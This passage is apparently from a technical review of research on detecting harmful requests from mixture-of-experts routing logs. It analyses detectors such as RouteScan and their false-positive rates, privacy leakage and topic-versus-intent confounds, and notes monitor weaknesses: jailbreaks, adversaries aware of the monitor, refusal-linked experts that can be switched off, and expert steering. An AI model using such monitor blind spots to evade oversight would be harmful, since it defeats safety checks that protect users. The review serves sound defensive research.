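| Concentration | 1 − effective coverage / coverage | 0.06 |

Here H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the shares, so exp(H) is the number of equally used experts that would have the same entropy. For OLMoE, the shares and the extra features come to 16 × (64 + 4) = 1,088 numbers.

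The extra features can be computed from the shares, so they add no information, but they may still help a linear classifier. Coverage also depends on prompt length, since longer prompts usually reach more experts.

### Selecting features that carry over

A detector can learn quirks of the benchmarks it trained on, such as a recurring phrase, and then fail on others. To avoid this, RouteScan gives each feature a reliability score, which is the product of three factors, so a feature must do reasonably well on all three to score highly. The discrimination factor is high if the feature separates harmful from harmless prompts by a similar amount in every training benchmark. The consistency factor is low if the direction of the difference changes between benchmarks or between random samples of the data. The third factor slightly favours earlier layers, because late-layer features may be specific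 to one source. It also lowers the score of features that mainly respond to borderline cases.

RouteScan keeps more features when the scores are spread more evenly. Suppose four features have 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the total score, and the target is 75%. RouteScan keeps the highest-scoring features until they reach the target, so it keeps two. If each has 25%, it raises the target, perhaps to 95%, and keeps all four. Features with higher scores also get more weight in the classifier, but every feature kept gets at least a minimum weight.

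The classifier is again a logistic regression. RouteScan limits the size of the regression's coefficients more strictly when harmful and harmless prompts are hard to separate in the validation data. It then converts the classifier's raw score s into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)). It fits a and b on validation prompts from the training benchmarks and flags a request if p is above 0.5.

This selection method is much more elaborate than the approach for Qwen3-VL, where the detector used every feature. Lv and colleagues don't compare it with a version that keeps all the features, so it is unknown how much the selection contributes to the results.

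### Accuracy on new benchmarks

Lv and colleagues tested RouteScan on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, each on two types of GPU, with a separate detector for each of the eight model-GPU combinations. They took harmful prompts from public benchmarks and made a harmless version of each by replacing only the malicious words. They tested the detectors on each benchmark in turn, after training them on the others.

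They report the area under the ROC curve, accuracy and the F1 score, but no false-positive rates. These can be worked out because the test sets contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If t is the share of harmful prompts detected, f the false-positive rate and A the accuracy, then

A = (t + 1 − f) / 2 and F1 = 2t / (t + f + 1)

Solving for t and f gives

t = (1 − A) · F1 / (1 − F1) and f = t − 2A + 1

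For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the A6000 GPU, the detector had an accuracy of 0.9548 and an F1 score of 0.9528 on the AdvBench benchmark. It therefore caught about 91% of the harmful prompts and flagged about 0.2% of the harmless ones. The table gives averages over the eight combinations of model and GPU.

| Benchmark left out of training | Area under the curve | Harmful prompts detected | False-positive rate | Range of false-positive rates |
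|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 91% | 1.0% | 0.2% to 2% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.979 | 90% | 5.6% | 2% to 12% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.946 | 89% | 13.6% | 4% to 22% |
| HarmBench | 0.987 | 98% | 15.7% | 9% to 22.5% |

RouteScan ranks prompts well on all four benchmarks, but its threshold transfers poorly to new sources of prompts. Its area under the curve is almost the same on HarmBench as on AdvBench, but it raises about 16 times as many false alarms on HarmBench. The same DeepSeek setup flagged 0.2% of harmless prompts on AdvBench and 22.5% on HarmBench. An operator could correct the threshold with labelled prompts from the new source, but won't have any when an unfamiliar kind of request first appears.

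The results don't show how much accuracy RouteScan loses on unfamiliar data, because Lv and colleagues report no test on new prompts from the training benchmarks. In a preliminary analysis of a single benchmark, HEx-PHI, a linear separation had an F1 score of 0.892, no better than most of the results on unfamiliar benchmarks. A new benchmark also may not contain a new kind of harm, because different benchmarks can include similar requests. Leaving out a whole category of harm, as Yang and colleagues did, is a harder test.

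The other main test was on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. For Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the detector's training data included plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks made with AutoDAN. The test jailbreaks came from two other methods, PAIR and CodeChameleon. The area under the curve was at least 0.954 in every case. In the worst of these cases, the accuracy of 0.847 implies that the detector caught about 85% of the jailbreaks and flagged 16% of the harmless prompts.

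However, the harmless prompts in this test had no jailbreak framing. A jailbreak can add a long role-play or unusual formatting, which changes the routing whatever the request is about, and RouteScan's coverage features also vary with prompt length. The detector may therefore be partly recognising the framing rather than the harmful content. A fairer test would put harmless requests in the same framing. Judging by the reported scores, each test set also probably had only about 60 to 100 prompts per class.

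Lv and colleagues don't compare RouteScan with any other detector, not even a simple one based on how often each word appears in the prompt. Such a detector could do well here because the harmful and harmless versions differ mainly in a few words. For the same reason, it's unclear whether RouteScan responds to intent or vocabulary. They also don't report how much the profiling slows the model. A hosted service usually processes several users' prompts in one batch, so an expert's threads work on tokens from all of them, and the provider would need some way to separate the profiling counts by request.

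The tests also don't cover an adversary who knows about the monitor. Lv and colleagues assume that malicious users can write any prompt and see the answers but can't see the GPU measurements. The jailbreaks in the tests were meant to fool the model, not RouteScan. The researchers also assume that the provider reports the measurements honestly, so the method would offer little protection against a provider that wanted to hide something.

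### What the auditor could learn about users

Lv and colleagues tested whether the measurements expose private information, using synthetic medical notes rewritten as user prompts. A program trained to reconstruct the prompts from the thread counts recovered little of the wording. The reconstructions had a word overlap of 0.16 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the program recovered no exact names, dates, ages or identification numbers. A language model checked 54 reconstructions for sensitive facts reworded from the originals and found none. With only 54 cases, the true rate of such leaks could still be as high as about 5%.

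General subjects were easier to recover. A probe trained to recognise prompts about cancer had an area under the curve of 0.746 on scenario types absent from its training data. When it was at least 90% confident, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 31% for guessing "cancer" every time. Probes for severe illness and recent illness did worse than chance on new scenarios, so their success on familiar ones probably came from the templates used to write the prompts.

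The measurements therefore reveal much less than the text, but they still carry some of its content. RouteScan depends on this, since it could not separate two nearly identical sentences if the counts didn't reflect the words that differ. Avinash's classifier identified the type of task from a similar signature, although that signature included some generated tokens. An auditor with labelled examples could train a detector for political or medical questions just as easily as one for harmful requests. Restricting the auditor to safety monitoring would require rules about how it may use the data.

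The failed reconstructions also don't show that recovery is impossible, because they test only one method. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of a text from the selections for each token. RouteScan's totals reveal far less because they omit token order, but they protect very short prompts less well, since each total then covers only a few tokens. Someone who suspected that a user had sent a particular text could also run that text through the same model and compare the totals, which Lv and colleagues don't test.

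### Why similar averages can still be separable

A smaller study seems to contradict these results. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found only modest differences in routing between 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts. Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers of eight experts, or 256 layer–expert pairs. For each prompt, Siddiky counted the fewest pairs needed to cover 80% of the routing. The average was 151.1 for harmless prompts and 154.3 for harmful ones.

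This measures how concentrated the routing is, not which experts a prompt uses. Suppose every harmless prompt sends 70% of its tokens to expert 1 and 10% to each of three others, while every harmful prompt sends 70% to expert 2 and 10% to each of the rest. Both kinds of prompt need two experts to cover 80% of their tokens, yet the share sent to expert 1 separates them perfectly. Mixtral shows a mild version of this, with nearly equal concentration in both groups but only three of the ten most-used pairs in common.

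Many small differences can also add up. Suppose each of the 256 pairs differs between the groups by only 0.2 standard deviations. A single pair would then have an area under the curve of about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If the pairs varied independently, the best weighted sum of all 256 would separate the groups by 0.2 × √256 = 3.2 standard deviations, with an area of about 0.99. Real experts are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but a detector doesn't need any single expert to differ much. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that the experts with the largest weights in their detector were mostly not those that individually looked most safety-related.

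Ten prompts per group are enough to make a very large difference in concentration unlikely, at least for prompts like these, but too few to establish a small one. Siddiky reports no significance test for the difference of 3.2 pairs, and its direction depends on the calculation. When Siddiky averaged the routing within each group before counting, harmful prompts needed slightly fewer pairs, 174 compared with 176. Twenty prompts are also too few to train and test a classifier on 256 features, and Siddiky didn't train one.

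The same caution applies to individual experts. Siddiky classified 22 pairs as preferring harmless prompts, 18 as preferring harmful ones and 216 as shared. A pair counted as having a preference if its average share differed by at least 0.05 between the two kinds of prompt, a cutoff chosen by looking at the data. If Mixtral routed 15-token prompts at random, about 12 of the 256 pairs would pass this cutoff by chance. Differences in subject between real prompts would push more pairs past it. Shuffling the harmful and harmless labels many times and repeating the count would show how many of the 40 preferences chance could explain.

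Siddiky also switched off the five experts with the strongest preference for harmless prompts, and Mixtral's refusals of 100 harmful prompts fell from 24 to 14. This suggests that these experts affect refusals, but Siddiky didn't compare them with five random experts. In a separate run with a different set of experts, Mixtral refused 34 of 100 before any were switched off, so the two baselines differed by as much as the reported effect.

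### Comparison with probes on hidden states

A provider with full access to its model could train a probe on hidden states instead. In principle, hidden states can't do worse than routing, but in practice a small training set or a poor choice of layer can make the probe perform worse.

For harm detection, Yang and colleagues ran both on the same model and data. They trained a linear probe on the final layer's hidden state in Qwen3-VL and used the same threshold of 0.4:

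| Signal | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered, average of four categories | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router logits, all layers | 5.5% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Hidden state, final layer | 9.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |

The router logits did slightly better than the hidden state, but they came from 48 layers, while the hidden state came from only one. The extra layers may explain the lead, since using more layers also helped routing in the experiment by Wang, Fayyaz and Peng. The comparison for harm also covers only one threshold. Yang and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.989 for the hidden state but don't report one for the router logits, so it isn't clear which ranks requests better.

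The difference may also be due to chance. The paper reports a test set of 1,000 requests per category, but every rate in the comparison is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests that only 200 were used. The false refusals would then number 11 and 19, a difference too small to be conclusive. None of the text-only studies covered here compares the two signals for detecting harm on the same model and data.

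Results from separate studies are only roughly comparable. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained probes on hidden states from all tokens and layers and tested them on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. On gpt-oss-20b, F1 scores ranged from 77% with simple pooling to 86% with a probe of 27 million parameters. RouteScan scored 86% to 95% on the same model, but half the prompts in its test sets were harmful.

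F1 depends heavily on the proportion of prompts that are harmful. A detector that catches 92% of harmful prompts and flags 9% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.92 when the two are equally common. If only one prompt in ten is harmful, the same detector scores 0.67. RouteScan's higher scores are therefore no evidence that routing is the better signal.

Probes on hidden states also do worse on unfamiliar data. Meyoyan and Del Corro found that their best probe for Llama-3.2-3B, a model without experts, scored 84.5% on ToxicChat when trained on it and 72.9% when trained on another dataset. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*, a 2025 study of Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy of linear probes fell from 89% or 90% to between 60% and 65% on unfamiliar data, depending on which internal values they used. Monitoring hidden states instead of routing would not by itself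 solve the problem of new kinds of harm.

The choice of layer matters for both signals. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), linear probes for harmful prompts were 76% accurate in the shallowest layers and up to 93% accurate in later ones. Yang and colleagues similarly had more false refusals with early-layer routing. More complex probes don't always help. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests probes that detect whether an AI agent has been exposed to instructions planted in the material it reads, and reports areas under the curve of 0.948 to 0.972 for linear probes and lower averages for small neural networks. Some harm probes for experts, such as those in *SAFEx* (2025), use what the experts compute rather than how the router chose them.

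Using routing instead of hidden states doesn't save much computation, because the model computes both anyway. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on hidden states to detect requests about biological weapons. Their best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much computation as the main model, and the most efficient of these probes added almost no computation.

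They also found a weakness that probably affects RouteScan. A probe on the average hidden state did badly on long prompts, because a short harmful passage had little effect on the average. A better method scores every token and keeps a running average:

Eₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 Eₜ₋₁

where sₜ is the score of token t and the average starts at zero. The final score is the highest value that E reaches. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and only three consecutive ones score 1, with the rest at 0, the ordinary average is 0.003, while the running average reaches 0.875. RouteScan adds up expert use over the entire prompt, so 20 harmful tokens in a 1,000-token document would make up only 2% of its record. Its detector can't use a running average because it never sees individual tokens.

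### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts makes a detector look more precise than it would be in use. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its 10,940 flags would be correct.

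The same calculation with RouteScan's rates gives:

| Detector | Detected | False-positive rate | Correct flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| RouteScan, average of all tests on new benchmarks | 92% | 9% | 920 | 89,910 | 1% |
| RouteScan, DeepSeek on A6000, AdvBench | 91% | 0.2% | 910 | 1,998 | 31% |
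| RouteScan, DeepSeek on A6000, HarmBench | 100% | 22.5% | 1,000 | 224,775 | 0.4% |

The estimate that 31% of flags would be correct is very uncertain, because the false-positive rate of 0.2% may come from a single false alarm. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, so one false alarm would give that rate if the test used all of them with their harmless partners. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, in which case only about 8% of the flags would be correct.

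These figures can't be used to predict performance in a real service. The harmless test prompts were edited versions of harmful ones, so ordinary questions about recipes or spreadsheets, which look less like harmful requests, might cause fewer false alarms. Real traffic also includes long documents, program code and conversations with many turns, which the short test prompts don't represent and which could shift the scores unpredictably.

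At this base rate, a detector that catches 95% of harmful requests would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half its flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take around 3,000 harmless prompts, even if the detector flagged none of them. The ordinary area under the curve is a poor measure of performance in this range, so Cunningham and colleagues use a version that gives equal weight to false-positive rates from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10%.

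A detector with many false alarms can still save work as a first filter. Cunningham and colleagues used a lightweight probe to screen requests and passed only the suspicious ones to a large classifier. This reduced computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy, although they didn't test users who deliberately target the first filter. With RouteScan's average rates, the second classifier would read about 91,000 of every million prompts, roughly 90,000 of them harmless, and would never see the 80 harmful ones that RouteScan missed. For an auditor who chose RouteScan to avoid reading users' prompts, the false alarms would reduce privacy as well as add work.

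## Whether routing follows harmful intent or only the topic

A detector can be accurate without responding to harm. Suppose 90% of the harmful prompts in a dataset mention weapons, and so do 10% of the harmless ones. A detector that flags every mention of weapons is then 90% accurate. On matched pairs of prompts about weapons, such as how to build a bomb and how to recognise one, it flags both prompts in each pair, so its accuracy falls to 50%.

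Intent here can only mean the intent the text expresses. If a toxicologist and a poisoner type the same question with nothing else in the conversation, the model computes the same hidden states for both, so no monitor that reads its internal values can tell them apart. A monitor can use routing to detect harmful intent only if routing changes when the wording reveals a harmful purpose, and changes in a similar way across topics.

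There is evidence for two views of how routing relates to safety. On one view, some experts specialise in recognising or refusing harmful requests, so those requests can be detected from which experts are used. On the other, the router picks experts by topic, and the same experts help whether the model answers the request or refuses it.

### Evidence for experts tied to safety

Safety training can change the router as well as the experts, so a router could learn to send harmful requests to experts that are good at refusing. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that safety training of all the parameters could meet its objective through changes in routing, without correcting the experts responsible for unsafe answers. A router can do this only if it can distinguish the hidden states of harmful prompts from those of other prompts, but the difference could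 still be in topic rather than intent.

*SAFEx* offers a method for finding such experts. The researchers compared plain harmful requests, the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, and harmless prompts. For each group, they looked for experts that the model used often and consistently:

1. Draw several random samples of prompts from the group.
2. In each sample, calculate the share of tokens that went to each expert, including tokens of the model's answers, and list the experts with the largest shares.
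3. Keep only the experts that appear on every sample's list.

They then defined two sets of safety-linked experts. The detection group contains the experts on the final lists for both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, so these should recognise harmful content in either form. The control group contains the experts on the plain-request list but not the jailbreak list. The models refused plain requests much more often than jailbreaks, so these experts might produce the refusals.

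Suppose three samples of plain requests give the lists {4, 7, 9}, {4, 7, 12} and {2, 4, 7}. Experts 4 and 7 are on all three. If the final list for jailbreaks is {7, 15}, expert 7 belongs to the detection group and expert 4 to the control group.

Neither definition uses the harmless prompts. If the final list for those prompts is also {4, 7}, both experts are heavily used for ordinary text, and their use is little evidence of harm. This is plausible because *SAFEx* reports that harmless prompts activate experts in much the same pattern as plain harmful ones. Repeated sampling doesn't help, since it removes experts that made the list by chance but keeps any that the whole group uses heavily because of its topics or style.

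The strongest evidence for the control group comes from switching its experts off:

| Model | Experts switched off | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

How much refusals fall depends on which experts are switched off. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching off the 12 experts in the table lowered refusals by 22 points, while switching off 15 experts chosen without the repeated sampling lowered them by 7.

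However, a model may need an expert to refuse harmful prompts even if the router selects that expert just as often for harmless ones. For example, if the router sends every prompt to expert 4, switching that expert off may stop the model from refusing, but knowing that it was selected doesn't help identify harmful prompts. The table therefore supports the claim that refusals depend on a few experts, but it doesn't establish that a monitor could recognise harmful prompts by tracking when the router selects those experts.

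The evidence for the detection group comes from the linear probes in the previous section, which don't read the router's weights. For each expert in the group, *SAFEx* trained a logistic regression on the expert's output vector, averaged over the prompt's tokens. These probes separated harmful from harmless prompts better than probes on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. Information about harm is therefore easier to read from the group's outputs, which is a reason to monitor expert outputs. But this isn't a result about routing, because an expert can process the same share of tokens in two prompts and produce very different outputs. The random experts may also have been used less, so a fairer baseline would be experts outside the group that are used equally often.

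In *MESA*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Sun, Huang and colleagues do report a difference in routing itself. They logged expert use in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 500 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 500 from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset. Examples from both datasets used some experts far more than others, but the safety examples relied on a narrower set of experts. The paper's method was fairly stable in which experts it selected. Selections based on 100 examples and on 1,000 others agreed on 82% of the experts in Qwen and 85% in DeepSeek.

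The two datasets differ in topic as well as in harm, and topic alone could produce this result. Suppose each topic has its own expert, which receives every token of every prompt on that topic. A dataset with 50 topics then uses 50 experts and one with five topics uses five, although routing is equally concentrated within each prompt. Routing for 500 harmless cooking questions would probably also be concentrated on fewer experts than routing for 500 general instructions. For the same reason, uneven routing across a dataset may not help a monitor much, because a monitor has to classify one prompt at a time. When Siddiky measured concentration prompt by prompt in Mixtral, it was almost equal for harmful and harmless prompts.

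Sun and colleagues also switched off the five or ten experts that the safety examples used most. In most settings, this left the models less safe than switching off the same number at random. Here too, heavily used experts may matter more than random ones for any behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show that these experts are specific to safety.

Another of their results fits the topic view better. They compared the most-used experts for harmless programming problems with those for two sets of harmful prompts. The programming experts overlapped more with the experts for Strata, which contains jailbreaks in the style of code, than with the experts for StrongREJECT, which contains ordinary harmful requests. In Qwen, programming and StrongREJECT shared fewer than 3% of their top experts. The obvious explanation is that code-like prompts use code experts, since both sets are harmful and harm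 alone can't explain the difference. A monitor that had learned the routing of ordinary harmful requests might therefore miss a harmful request written as code.

### Evidence that routing follows the topic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, argue that routers choose experts mainly by topic, and that the chosen experts then determine whether the model refuses. If refusals depended on a separate route, they reason, switching between refusing and complying should change the routing about as much as switching topics does. They tested this in three ways:

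- Matched prompts: they rewrote harmful prompts to remove the harmful intent while keeping the topic and sentence structure.
- Refusal instruction: they put an instruction that leads to a refusal in front of harmless programming and translation tasks.
- Forced answers: they gave the model a harmful prompt followed by a ready-made refusal, then the same prompt followed by a ready-made compliant answer.

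They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the routing weights at the same token position and averaged it over tokens and layers. For some comparisons, they also counted how many of the eight most heavily weighted experts in each layer were the same.

| Comparison | Divergence | Shared experts among the top 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched harmful and harmless prompts | 0.10 | not reported |
| Random pairs of harmful prompts | 0.24 | not reported |
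| Random pairs of harmless prompts | 0.23 | not reported |
| Programming tasks, with and without refusal instruction | 0.01 | 7.0 |
| Translation tasks, with and without refusal instruction | 0.03 | 7.7 |
| Programming and translation, both with refusal instruction | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Refusal and compliant answer to the same prompt | 0.01 to 0.04 | 7.2 to 7.9 |
| Refusals of different prompts | 0.03 to 0.35 | 5.3 to 6.7 |

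In every test, changing the topic or prompt moved the routing more than changing the safety behaviour or intent did. For the forced answers, this held in all three models used (gpt-oss, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V2). The paper doesn't name the model used for the other comparisons.

Only the matched prompts directly test whether routing can reveal harmful requests. In the test with forced answers, the prompt is the same both times, so its routing is too. The result suggests that monitors that log the answer can't easily detect from its routing whether the model is complying. But a model that would have refused may process a forced compliant answer differently from a model that wrote the answer itself. The refusal instruction changes how the model should respond to a harmless task, which is different from a request for something harmful. That test also uses the difference between programming and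 translation as a yardstick, which is a generous measure of the effect of topic because the two tasks also differ in format and vocabulary.

The results for forced answers also vary more than the ranges suggest. In gpt-oss, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt differed in only 0.08 of the top eight experts per layer, compared with 2.66 for refusals of different prompts. In Qwen, the figures were 0.82 and 1.29, so switching from refusing to complying changed almost two thirds as many top experts as switching prompts did. Qwen's divergence showed a much wider gap, with 0.01 for the same prompt and 0.35 for different prompts. The two measures can disagree because the divergence compares individual tokens, while the expert count first adds up the weights over the whole answer.

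A difference of 0.82 experts per layer comes to about 39 experts over Qwen's 48 layers. *SAFEx* found that switching off 12 experts in an earlier version of the same model lowered refusals by 22 points. The lists of top experts can therefore be nearly identical even if the model uses a small set of experts more when it refuses. The two papers may be emphasising different parts of the same pattern.

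The comparison of matched prompts uses only seven pairs, and some are not closely matched. One pair changes a single word, turning a request to destroy a family's happiness into a request to create it. But another matches a question about sleeping with a married man's wife to one about courting a girl, and a third matches deceiving one's boss to getting a good job. In the last two pairs, the topic changes along with the intent, which should increase the divergence.

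Zhang and colleagues' matched prompts also share long openings, such as "Give step-by-step instructions for how to", which lowers the figure further. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so two prompts that start with the same words have identical routing until the first word that differs. Of the 65 word positions that the seven pairs have in common, 30 come before the first difference and add nothing to the divergence. In random pairs of the harmful prompts, only about 6% of positions come before the first difference.

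If words are a fair stand-in for tokens, the matched pairs diverge by about 0.10 / 0.54 ≈ 0.19 once their texts differ. The same correction gives 0.24 / 0.94 ≈ 0.25 for random harmful pairs. Matched prompts would then diverge about three quarters as much as unrelated ones, compared with less than half before the correction. This estimate is rough, but it shows how much the result depends on where the changed words come in the sentence.

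A larger divergence wouldn't prove that routing responds to intent either. Routing might change just as much between two harmless words, such as "describe" and "create", as between "create" and "destroy". The study doesn't include harmless pairs like this, so it can't separate the effect of harmful intent from that of ordinary changes in wording.

### Small distances and usable signals

Even if it were well established that intent changes routing much less than topic does, a detector might still work well. A linear probe needs harmful prompts to differ from harmless ones in a consistent direction, whereas the divergence measures only how far apart two records are. Zhang and colleagues measured that distance but didn't train a classifier, so their results don't show whether a probe would work.

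Suppose a routing record has 100 features. The topic shifts each feature at random, with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful intent adds 1 to the same 16 features whatever the topic. A matched pair, with the same topic but different intent, then differs by 1 in 16 features, so the two records are √16 = 4 apart. Two prompts with different topics and the same intent differ in all 100 features and are typically √200 ≈ 14.1 apart. By this measure, topic has a much larger effect than intent.

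Suppose a probe adds up the 16 features that respond to intent. Harmful intent raises the total by 16, while topic makes it vary with a standard deviation of only √16 = 4, because the topic effects on different features partly cancel. The averages for harmful and harmless prompts are therefore four standard deviations apart. If topic effects are normally distributed, the area under the ROC curve is 0.998, and a threshold halfway between the averages catches 97.7% of harmful prompts and flags 2.3% of harmless ones. The probe works just as well on new topics, since intent always moves the same features in the same direction.

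The distance can be the same even when there is no usable signal. Suppose intent still moves each of the 16 features by 1, but up or down at random, in a different pattern for every prompt.

| | Consistent effect of intent | Random effect of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a matched pair | 4 | 4 |
| Typical distance between topics | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Area under the curve, linear probe | 0.998 | 0.5 |

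A study that reported only distances couldn't tell these two cases apart.

The published divergences are large enough to allow for the consistent case. For small differences, the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. The squared distances in the example are 16 and 200, so intent has 8% as large an effect as topic. In Zhang and colleagues' data, even without the correction for shared openings, the matched pairs diverged 43% as much as random harmful pairs. Some of that divergence surely comes from wording, but a much smaller consistent effect could be enough.

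Their results still suggest that a detector may learn to recognize topic rather than intent. Suppose the training data consist of harmful prompts about weapons and harmless prompts about cooking. The two topics differ in all 100 features, while harmful and harmless intent differ in only 16, so a probe can separate the training prompts mostly by topic. Nothing in the training data favors the 16 features that would still work on other subjects. The probe may therefore flag a harmless question about weapons, even though the routing record contains the information needed to let it pass.

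Training on matched pairs reduces this problem. Within a pair, the topic affects both records equally, so subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of intent and of any change in wording. Averaging these differences over many topics should keep the effects that are consistent across topics and cancel much of the rest. RouteScan's edited prompts are fairly close to matched pairs, but replacing the malicious words may also have changed the topic.

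### The missing test on matched pairs

*False Sense of Security* (2025) shows how badly a detector can do when a test removes its shortcuts. The study trained probes on models' internal values, not on routing, to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. It then tested them on "cleaned" prompts, in which a language model had replaced the harmful content but kept the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes' accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points on these harmless prompts. The lowest accuracy was 8%, which means that the probe flagged about 92% of them as malicious.

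The probes had apparently learned how malicious prompts are phrased. The cleaned prompts kept this phrasing but not the topic, so the test shows that the probes depend on sentence structure, but it can't show whether a detector responds to topic rather than intent. Structure alone can't explain RouteScan's accuracy on its edited prompts, but the topic or a few telling words might.

To tell whether routing follows harmful intent or only the topic, researchers would need to measure detection accuracy on pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched by topic, with whole topics left out of training. None of the routing studies covered here does this. Yang and colleagues left kinds of harm out of training, but didn't match their harmful and harmless requests by topic. RouteScan left out benchmarks, but these can share topics with the training data.

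One version of the test could use 20 topics, such as medicines, identity documents and computer networks, with 50 matched pairs for each. The researchers would train a detector on the routing of prompts from 19 topics, test it on the remaining topic, and repeat until every topic had been left out once. They should log routing only for prompt tokens, so that the detector can't use a refusal in the answer to identify a harmful prompt. They should also report the false-positive rate at a threshold fixed before the test, and how often the harmful prompt in a pair scores higher than its partner.

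Seven pairs would be far too few, because a detector that guessed at random would rank at least six of them correctly about 6% of the time. With 1,000 independent pairs, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The true margin would be wider because pairs on the same topic resemble each other.

The test would also need several comparisons:

- A word count for each prompt, with a classifier trained on the same pairs. If it did as well as routing, words such as "steal" could explain the result.
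- Pairs of harmless prompts with as many changed words as the harmful and harmless pairs. They would show how much routing changes when only the wording does.
- Pairs that use nearly the same words for different purposes, such as how to steal a password without being noticed and how to notice that someone is stealing a password. A word count would have little to go on.
- A probe on the hidden states from the same layers and tokens. If it succeeded where routing failed, the model would represent the harmful purpose in a form that its routing doesn't make easy to read.

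If the detector's accuracy were near 50% on the left-out topics but high on familiar ones, that would be strong evidence that it had learned topics or their vocabulary. If accuracy stayed high on new topics, including on the pairs with nearly the same words, routing would have to reflect something closer to intent, even if topic accounted for most of the distance between prompts.

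## What happens to a routing monitor when the routes change

Even a detector that passed a test on matched pairs would have passed it for only one version of one model. Developers retrain models, operators adjust them while they run, and some users try to defeat their safeguards. The case for monitoring a model through its routing therefore depends on three assumptions:

- Processing a harmful request leaves a trace in the routing.
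- The trace stays stable, so a detector trained on today's logs will still work on next month's.
- Nobody can remove the trace and keep the harmful behaviour.

Benchmarks provide evidence of a trace in the routing, although it may reflect topic more than intent. There is much less evidence that the trace is stable or hard to remove.

How much this matters depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A request monitor, like the detectors described earlier, uses the prompt's routing to estimate whether the request is harmful. A behaviour monitor would use routing to tell whether the model is refusing or complying, or whether a new version is less safe than the old one. If someone removed a model's refusals without changing its routing, a behaviour monitor would miss the change, but a request monitor could still flag the same prompts.

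### Different routes from the same weights

Routes can change even if the model's weights stay the same. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training language models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in another. Both programs run the same model, but they round numbers differently because their low-level code and numerical precision differ. When two experts' logits are nearly equal, rounding can change which one is chosen. A different expert's output then enters the hidden state, so later layers may route the token differently too.

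This causes enough trouble in training that developers have built a remedy. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes software that records which experts the model used when it generated a text and makes the training program use the same ones. Some serving software can already return the selected experts along with the text, which also makes logging easier for a monitor.

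A detector should therefore learn from logs made with the software and precision the operator will use, and the operator should retest it after an update. A signature that averages hundreds of tokens probably changes little, because only near-ties flip and some of the flips cancel out. A list of the experts chosen for the last prompt token is more fragile. These papers are about stable training, however, and don't measure the effect on a detector.

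### Steering the experts

An operator can also change routes on purpose while the model runs. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) present SteerMoE, a method for doing this that was first released in 2025. They find experts that the router uses more in one kind of behaviour than in its opposite, then promote or suppress them.

To score an expert, they run the model on many pairs of texts and calculate

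Δ = A₁/N₁ − A₂/N₂

where A₁ is the number of tokens that the router sends to the expert in the first texts of the pairs, and N₁ is the number of tokens in those texts. A₂ and N₂ are the same counts for the second texts. If an expert processes 300 of 1,000 tokens in the first texts and 100 of 1,000 in the second, Δ is 0.2. A large positive score links the expert to the first behaviour and a large negative score links it to the second.

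One target behaviour was faithfulness, which means basing the answer on a supplied document. The first text in each pair contained a document and a question about it, and the second only the question. Fayyaz and colleagues counted only the question's tokens, which are the same in both texts, so any difference in routing must come from what precedes the question.

The safety pairs are less well controlled. Both texts in a pair start with the same harmful prompt, but one continues with a refusal and the other with a harmful answer, and the counts cover both responses. The refusals use stock apologies, so some high-scoring experts may respond to the wording of an apology.

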